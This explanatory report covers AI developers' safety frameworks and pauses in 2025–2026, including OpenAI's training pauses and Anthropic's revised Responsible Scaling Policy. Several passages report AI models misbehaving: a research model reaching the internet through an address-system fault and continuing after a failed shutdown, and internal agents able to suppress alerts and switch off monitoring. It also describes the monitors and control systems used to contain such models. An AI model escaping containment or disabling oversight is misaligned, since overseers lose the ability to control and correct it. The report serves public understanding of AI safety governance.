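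OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. On 7 August it also concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have cyberattack abilities at the "Critical" level, for which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

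OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research. Automated detectors now monitor the models' activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a top-level alert, the company expects them to pause the work. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. The 20% that OpenAI promised its superalignment team was separate, and was meant for finding ways to control much stronger models rather than for guarding current ones.

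On 20 September a model that should have been offline consulted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. It used another gap, a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person responded three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

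OpenAI described its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses first. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that a model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before it reaches the public. The nonprofit's safety and security committee, which the attorneys general had insisted on keeping, oversees these decisions.

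OpenAI has also begun to introduce safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. For an AI training run, it might argue that the model can't reach the internet and cite every failed escape attempt as evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to produce for AI with the rigour of aviation. In September these were early guidelines, and OpenAI was still working on the framework to formalise them.

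### Rivals, incidents or regulators?

OpenAI did not copy the first pause from Anthropic, its most safety-focused competitor. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. Anthropic may still have influenced OpenAI indirectly. The two companies signed a joint letter about "pacing" frontier development, and Altman publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The letter and Altman's support made it easier for OpenAI to defend a pause, but they do not explain its timing.

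OpenAI's new safeguards appear to be responses to its own incidents. It restricted its research systems straight after the Hugging Face break-in, and dates the second pause from the day of the September escape. The repairs also address the specific faults. After the model escaped through the address system, engineers added two independent barriers there. The 35-second control system addresses the danger exposed by the failed shutdown, because it can halt a model even if the researcher's own program has no working off switch.

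Most of the official pressure came later. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had already begun restricting its research systems but had not yet announced the first pause. Senators from both parties sent questions in September (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). California opened an investigation that month and had served a subpoena by 2 October, the day after the second pause ended. The White House pushed in the opposite direction, with President Trump saying in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

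Regulators could still have influenced OpenAI before they acted, since its managers knew that a break-in at another company would bring lawsuits and subpoenas, which gave them a reason to take the incidents seriously. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate framework to show how its practices fitted California's new AI law and the European Union's code of practice, and said that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required. But there is no sign that any official ordered either pause.

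Employees probably added to the pressure. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Toner, whom Altman's supporters had forced off the board in 2023, called the pause a positive sign.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act. A model that escapes can damage the company's own systems, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Containment is therefore easier to justify to investors than a precaution that benefits only outsiders. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept some delay when the danger is immediate and partly threatens the company itself, which is a lower standard than the charter's promise to stop competing.

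The states that had approved the restructuring later took action against OpenAI. Delaware served the company with a subpoena a year after letting it convert (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing that it had knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety. He also pointed to OpenAI's October disclosure that some agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A spokesman replied that OpenAI had been open about the problem and that the suit singled it out for a challenge every major laboratory had identified (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

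The lawsuit came two days before OpenAI published its account of the new arrangements, but most of them were already in place, so the lawsuit cannot have caused them. It could make them harder to abandon, however. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender any profits from the risks it took. If he wins, the court could turn some of OpenAI's voluntary precautions into legal duties, though the order would not stop its competitors from training as they do now.

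## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: what rivals copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Three months later, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework*, which required the extra safeguards for Astra in 2026. By the end of 2025, all the leading American developers had a similar framework. This is the strongest evidence that a safety-focused developer can influence its rivals. The documents are public, so anyone can check how much of Anthropic's policy the others copied.

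### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program is at ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it might give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

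The levels work through if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, meaning a specified dangerous ability, Anthropic must pause training or delay release until the matching safeguards are ready. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), this structure can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. People who think an AI catastrophe is far-fetched can accept a rule they expect never to apply, and people who expect one soon can accept a rule that would stop development in time, though both are relying on the tests to be accurate.

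The first danger Anthropic developed tests for was biological weapons. When a model knows a great deal of virology, testers cannot rely on its refusal to help with a weapon, because someone who stole the model could cheaply remove its training to refuse. They therefore have to judge what the model could do after further training that costs up to 1% of the original budget, and compare its help with what a person could get from search engines and textbooks. Summarising published papers adds little, but a model that could guide a beginner past the practical obstacles to making a weapon would reach ASL-3.

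Anthropic would then need one set of safeguards to keep training the model and another to release it. To continue training, it would need security good enough that terrorists and criminals probably couldn't steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a government could steal them only at considerable expense. To release the model, it would need automatic detection of dangerous requests, and leading experts would have to fail to extract dangerous help after dozens of hours of trying on each subject. Anthropic promised not to release the model unless it passed this test, whereas a company that promises only to run the test can release the model whatever the result.

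Dangerous abilities can appear partway through training, so Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and each time its "effective compute" quadrupled. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as additional computing power. Anthropic also aimed to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If the danger begins at 600 units, the threshold is 100. A model that passes at 99 units is next tested at 396, which is above the threshold but still well short of 600.

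The policy also created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would report on compliance every quarter. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also wrote that just because other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then it would consult governments before loosening its rules.

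When Anthropic announced the policy, it hoped that adoption by other frontier developers would create a "race to the top" in which companies competed to solve safety problems. A company would have to finish the safeguards before selling its next model, which would give it a commercial reason to fund safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extended the idea to governments at the British government's AI summit in November 2023. Companies and countries would "build off each others' ideas", according to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, and governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing rules. He called such policies a prototype for regulation.

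### Who followed, and when

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. A few days later, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including Inflection, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in Paris the following February. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published a framework or a draft in February 2025.

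Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later, making twenty in all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Of the other eight, IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the remaining six had published nothing. They included Inflection, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

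Since then, developers have mostly revised existing frameworks. Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July, is version 3.4. In mid-2026, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers that never signed the Seoul commitments. The practice has therefore spread through the American industry, which trains the most capable models, but not to several strong competitors abroad.

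### How much of the policy they copied

The policy's threshold for biological weapons spread most clearly to other developers. By 2025 Anthropic's threshold was roughly that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI's is that a model could help a "novice" create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. Magic, G42 and Microsoft have similar wording. Google DeepMind's threshold is vaguer and refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". Cohere, a Canadian company that sells to businesses, concentrates on more ordinary harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

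METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each of the main elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

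Every company promises safeguards and accountability, which most large companies would want anyway. Fewer include the elements that could force them to give up a product, such as conditions for halting development. The count also makes the frameworks look stronger than they are, because a company gets the same credit for "we will stop" as for "we may consider stopping".

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, measured the strength of the promises in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving more credit for firm commitments than for discretionary ones. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere came last with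 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores look very poor partly because SaferAI used a standard from industries with decades of experience. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. OpenAI's written commitments essentially matched Anthropic's, while the typical company had promised about half as much.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision on every criterion from the twelve existing frameworks. Anthropic scored 20 points lower, because several rivals had better provisions on some criteria. OpenAI has a standing group that advises its managers on safety decisions. G42, an Emirati company, promised yearly external audits of its compliance, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five leading developers.

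If companies had been copying and improving on each other's practices, as Anthropic hoped, these provisions should have spread, and the leaders should have scored close to 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the best provisions together would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%. Improving governance needs no scientific breakthrough, since banks have long had risk officers and audit committees. Yet eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of AI risk, and only Anthropic described such a post in any detail. Ten scored zero for having an oversight body outside the board, like Anthropic's trust. Rivals copied the parts of the RSP that describe dangers and safeguards, but mostly left out the parts that make someone responsible for raising objections.

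The study has limits. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Companies well behind the frontier can promise more because they are less likely to have to act on their promises. Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, so the scores don't reflect careful practices that a company leaves out of its framework or promises that it breaks. xAI, for instance, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on them.

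Some of the copied policies also got weaker. xAI's draft of February 2025 set numerical limits for cyberattack abilities. Grok 4 exceeded those limits in July, and the final version, published in August, left them out. xAI also changed "would" to "may" in many statements about its own actions. Google DeepMind's second version named three internal councils that would review decisions, but its third refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear reason for the changes. They may have kept stronger rules internally, but outsiders can't tell.

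Several frameworks now also measure a model's danger against what competitors have already released, which Anthropic had refused to do in 2023. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. Google DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds to that of rivals' models. By May 2025 Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Such clauses can weaken safeguards across the industry. If one developer releases a dangerous model, a second developer's model adds less to the total risk, so the second developer can release it with fewer safeguards. A third developer can then cite both releases to justify doing the same.

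METR had foreseen this pressure in its 2023 proposal. It suggested that a cautious company might sometimes continue its work after others had made the world more dangerous, but only once it had exhausted other options, including campaigning hard for regulation. The company would also have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe, a condition METR probably included because few companies would want to meet it.

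### Filters for biological weapons

Anthropic's policy most clearly changed what the company does in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards with a new model, Claude Opus 4. The safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block those that could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic (2026), the company's own review of its policy, says that the need to comply pushed the company to develop better classifiers, and that the safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

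Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold. Its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing a written test doesn't prove that a model can help a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concluded that this approach had largely failed.

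Anthropic also wrote that some other companies had introduced similar classifiers, without naming any. OpenAI had one a month before Anthropic activated its safeguards. Its o3 and o4-mini models, released in April 2025, came with a monitor that looked for biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI added more safeguards in July, when it decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as having reached the company's "High" threshold for biology. xAI described filters for the same subjects in August. Rivals could have learned from the classifier research that Anthropic published early that year, but the order of events suggests that the companies were responding to the same problem at about the same time.

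If so, the influence may have come through the earlier documents. OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's, required safeguards before the release of a model with dangerous biological abilities. When both companies' models approached that point in the same spring, the companies had already publicly said what they would do. A company without a framework could also have added a filter, but it would first have had to settle the argument with its sales staff.

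The filters are a more substantial precaution than a published policy. They use computing power on every conversation they check, and they sometimes block a legitimate biologist. But a filter works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and some other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run those models without a filter. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a dangerous model with public weights might be unable to pass its tests. So the filters make misuse harder with the best American models, but they can't stop somebody from using a slightly weaker model that has none.

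### Did the gap between leader and followers close?

If rivals were catching up with Anthropic, independent grades should show it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on six subjects, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The panel uses the American grading scale, in which an A+ is 4.3, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. The scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in the summers of those years.

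| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Gap behind Anthropic, 2025 | Gap behind Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | 1.41 | 2.01 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | 2.02 | 1.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | 2.27 | 2.19 |

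Five of the six followers' scores moved closer to Anthropic's, but none rose by as much as one step on the scale, such as from C to C+. The largest change was a drop in xAI's score, even though xAI had published its final framework between the two editions.

Even the small gains may not be real. Only four of the six reviewers from 2025 were on the seven-member panel in 2026, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give the evidence. The institute also increased the number of indicators from 33 to 37, and two of the new ones cover serious safety incidents and military use of AI. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work. Under the old list, Anthropic's score might have risen, and the gap would then have closed less than the table shows.

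The grades for safety frameworks alone follow a different pattern. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C and Google DeepMind got a D+. A year later Anthropic had a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. All three improved, but Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI and kept roughly the same lead over Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's grade rose even though it had dropped its promise to pause on its own a few months earlier. Reviewers praised the detail of the new framework, including its provisions for outside review, but one thought that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own promises to pause. So the documents became more detailed while the most demanding promise in them became less firm, and an average grade hides this because one change offsets the other.

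A grade also can't show whether a framework caused a company to improve. Andrew King and Michael Lenox faced the same problem in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), their study of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary code. The industry's trade association introduced the code in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but the association did not punish those that fell short.

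King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies, adjusting for each plant's size and the kind of chemicals it made. Members' emissions fell after the code began, but they fell no faster than non-members' emissions, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit penalties, a voluntary code can shelter companies that want the reputation without the expense.

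Nobody can yet run the same comparison for AI. Nearly all the American developers have frameworks, and those without one, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, operate under different laws and have different resources and business models. AI also has no standard measure, like tonnes of toxic emissions, that every developer has to report. The chemical study therefore can't prove that safety frameworks are useless, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters are some evidence that they aren't. But the study does mean that a company's improvement after publishing a framework is weak evidence that the framework caused it.

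### Would the frameworks have appeared without Anthropic?

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", and gave its own policy some of the credit. That timing is right for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months. The idea also came from outside Anthropic. Amodei told the British summit that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, had suggested such policies first. Christiano had led the 2017 research on training AI from human preferences. Anthropic thanked him in its policy, along with METR, which was then part of the center and called ARC Evals.

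A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR wrote that it had been consulting "several parties" and that it was realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within months. A British minister and a California state senator had already discussed responsible scaling in public. If Anthropic had declined to go first, METR could have offered the idea to somebody else.

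Before its November summit, the British government also pressed the leading developers to publish their safety policies, and it asked them to cover subjects including "responsible capability scaling". They replied in late October. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy it already had and repeats the hope for a race to the top. OpenAI replied that it was writing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which became the *Preparedness Framework*. It said it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model can become much more capable without becoming much larger. OpenAI's staff clearly had Anthropic's policy in mind, but they were also responding to the government's request.

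Public officials had even more influence on the later frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the same month as a deadline that governments had set at Seoul. Companies could also see laws coming, and California and the European Union have since made such documents part of their rules. This history fits all three of the pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described: companies imitated one another in an uncertain field, governments pressed them, and a small group of researchers who had often worked together supplied the design.

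Anthropic probably made the frameworks appear sooner and in a more demanding form. Once Anthropic, which was competing at the frontier, had accepted METR's proposal, a rival could no longer say that no serious developer could work under such a policy, and the British government had a real example to show the others. Anthropic's early version was also specific, with fixed intervals between tests and a security standard for each level. If the governments had started with the vague promises companies usually offer, the first frameworks might have looked more like Cohere's.

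This upward influence is real but smaller than the number of published frameworks suggests. Without Anthropic's policy, METR and the governments would probably still have obtained some kind of framework from OpenAI and Google DeepMind within a year or two. It is harder to say whether those frameworks would have included a biological weapons threshold before the models of 2025 came close to one. If not, OpenAI might have released its 2025 models with weaker safeguards, which would mean Anthropic's early start mattered a good deal.

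## Anthropic's own change: the pause commitment and the stock market listing

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up the most demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The promise, made in 2023, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the safeguards that the whole industry would need, then adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

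Anthropic had already loosened several of the policy's details. In October 2024 it doubled the time allowed between tests to six months, after finishing its latest round three days late. It also dropped the fixed sixfold margin between the warning threshold and the expected danger, because it could not reliably calculate one. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, and some are persuasive, since staff with six months can design better tests than staff with three. These changes left in place the basic rule that a model without its safeguards had to wait, but version 3 removed it.

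### Plans, goals and reports

For each dangerous ability, Anthropic now describes what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological or chemical weapon, the two are nearly the same, because Anthropic promises to keep its existing filters and security.

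Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own commitments differ most for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that a developer with such a model show that even a powerful state could not steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports, but it may go ahead before it meets the standard it recommends.

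Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it calls public but not binding, and grades its own progress. Some goals are easy, such as launching security research projects, which it had done by April 2026. A harder goal was to build an automated system that finds more ways around Anthropic's biological weapons filters than all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

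Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal model that poses significant extra risk. Anthropic must explain in the report why the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, its board and the outsiders on its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model capable of roughly doubling the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements.

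Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require a pause, and described this as a clarification. It also let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the number of employees who must see the complete Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, because some of the information was highly sensitive.

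Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also clarifies that the threshold for automated research is crossed only if overall AI progress speeds up. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools brought it back to normal, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though the tools had doubled the pace compared with a world without them. The definition matters because several of the remaining promises apply only to models above that threshold.

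Those promises are in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon match such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. It also promises to try seriously to match any better safeguard that a rival has introduced at a similar cost, but it doesn't promise to delay a model to do so.

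The appendix doesn't cover a close race with one careless competitor. If four of five leading developers can show their models are safe and the fifth cannot, Anthropic has no duty to wait, because it is not far ahead and not every rival is careful. This is the situation that originally worried Anthropic, and the one in which waiting would hurt it most.

### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

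Part of Anthropic's explanation is that its ambiguous biology results had given it little proof to show governments. Officials had also come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level.

Anthropic also said that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND, a research institute that has described five levels of security for AI models. RAND considers the highest level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and says reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its upper safety levels loosely enough to pass them, but said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

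These difficulties explain why Anthropic might have had to pause for a long time, but the original promise was meant for a time when safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's case for not pausing therefore also depends on an argument about competitors. It wrote that if a careful company stops and others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In 2023 Anthropic had refused to excuse its own risks by pointing to other companies, but it now held that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

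Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR devise such policies in 2023, led the rewrite after joining Anthropic. He has long experience of the problem, and he also has a financial interest in Anthropic's success because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He argued that a safety target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. For example, the biological weapons filters had needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy made those departments cooperate. But Anthropic's leaders thought they might need security against state hackers within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to get it that soon without a pause that could last for years. He expected rivals to take advantage of such a pause and officials to think Anthropic was being alarmist.

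He also thought the old rule discouraged honesty. Concluding that a model had crossed a high threshold could halt the whole company, so staff had a reason to conclude that it had not. Under the new policy, they can call a risk high without automatically stopping work. This should make the reports more candid, but it also makes a worrying conclusion easier to ignore.

Karnofsky thought a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances, but he doubted that anyone could describe them well enough in advance to promise one. He also wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies, and that he regretted how strongly the original policy had suggested one.

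### What people believed Anthropic had promised

Many people outside Anthropic had understood the policy differently, partly because of what its employees told them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Ulysses had himself tied up so he could not steer towards the Sirens. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, once rebuked a critic who had complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, saying the conditions were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had meant only that the text stated where the limits were, not that the company would never move them.

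The exchange appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long criticism by Zvi Mowshowitz in his AI newsletter. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and he prefers an open change to a quiet breach later. But he argues that people had relied on the promise when choosing jobs and deciding whether to support the company, and that Anthropic, having benefited from their trust, should accept the consequences of disappointing them. He concludes that the policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent", and that the company's experiment in governing itself is over.

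One reply is that the promise already had an exception, the competitor clause Anthropic added in October 2024. Mowshowitz answers that this clause was for emergencies caused by someone else. Under version 3, Anthropic can be the first to cross the threshold.

Sophie Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, judged the change more favourably in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They disliked it at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but became more positive after studying the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Williams and Freund thought it better to drop a promise that the company would not have kept. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already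 in use, and that no other frontier company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to cut from its reports. They thought it could have promised a minimum level of staffing for safety work, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models, without giving up much. They also argued that if only governments can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation than it had.

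The new reports and goals are useful to outsiders, but in a Risk Report Anthropic only tells the public what danger it thinks it is creating. The pause commitment, which the reports and goals replaced, would have obliged the company to stop creating that danger, at least until the board changed the policy. On the third of the five tests, Anthropic kept the biological weapons safeguards it had built but gave up the promise that would have forced it to build the next ones.

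### Who moved first?

Other companies had already made their safety promises depend on their rivals in this way, although Anthropic had introduced an early version of the idea. METR suggested a narrow exception of this kind in 2023, and the companies then wrote broader ones.

| Date | Company | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It may loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
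| October 2024 | Anthropic | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Meta | It counts only dangers that its own model would uniquely make possible |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Some safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption may depend on others |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
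| February 2026 | Anthropic | It drops the pause commitment and makes stronger safeguards depend on its rivals or on a clear lead |

The companies' promises to pause had also differed from the start. OpenAI's 2023 framework barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added the competitor clause, though it said it would publicly announce any change made under it and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind had promised less, saying in its first framework, from May 2024, only that it might put work on hold in response to a dangerous model. Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing a model with critical risk, but the word "uniquely" meant a similar model from another company could release it from the promise.

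In its July 2026 safety index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so Meta must have retreated from its original promise within about sixteen months of making it. One reviewer on the institute's panel thought that developers now share the view that they need not apply a rule strictly when competitors do not, and that this could lead them to lower their standards together.

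Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI and that several of its reviewers share its fears. They may therefore judge the companies harshly, but anyone can check the changes by comparing public documents.

The dates only partly support another reviewer's claim that Anthropic's retreat weakened frameworks throughout the industry. Rivals wrote their competitor clauses ten to twelve months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, so that change cannot have caused them. Anthropic's broader clause of October 2024 could have prompted them, since it came first and other companies were studying Anthropic's policy closely. But those companies could also have taken the idea from METR or arrived at it under the same commercial pressure.

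Google DeepMind may also have influenced Anthropic. It had distinguished its own plans from its recommendations for the industry a year before Anthropic adopted a similar distinction. If Anthropic learned from that example, the company that had started the frameworks followed a rival towards a weaker one. Other developers may now cite Anthropic when they weaken their own frameworks further. Williams and Freund worried that they would do so without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

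### Pausing if everyone else does

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped. No company offered to pause first. The proposals left open what would start or end a pause and who would decide.

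Such a conditional promise has some value. If each company sincerely prefers a joint pause to a race, a government that could organise and verify a pause would meet less resistance than the industry's earlier statements suggested. But until someone organises a pause, every company can keep the promise without changing what it does.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a sceptical commentary by Trent (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis all agreed within hours. Trent suspects that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies by protecting their lead, a concern similar to Stigler's. But slowing everyone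 at the frontier could also help those behind it to catch up, so the effect would depend on which companies the rules covered.

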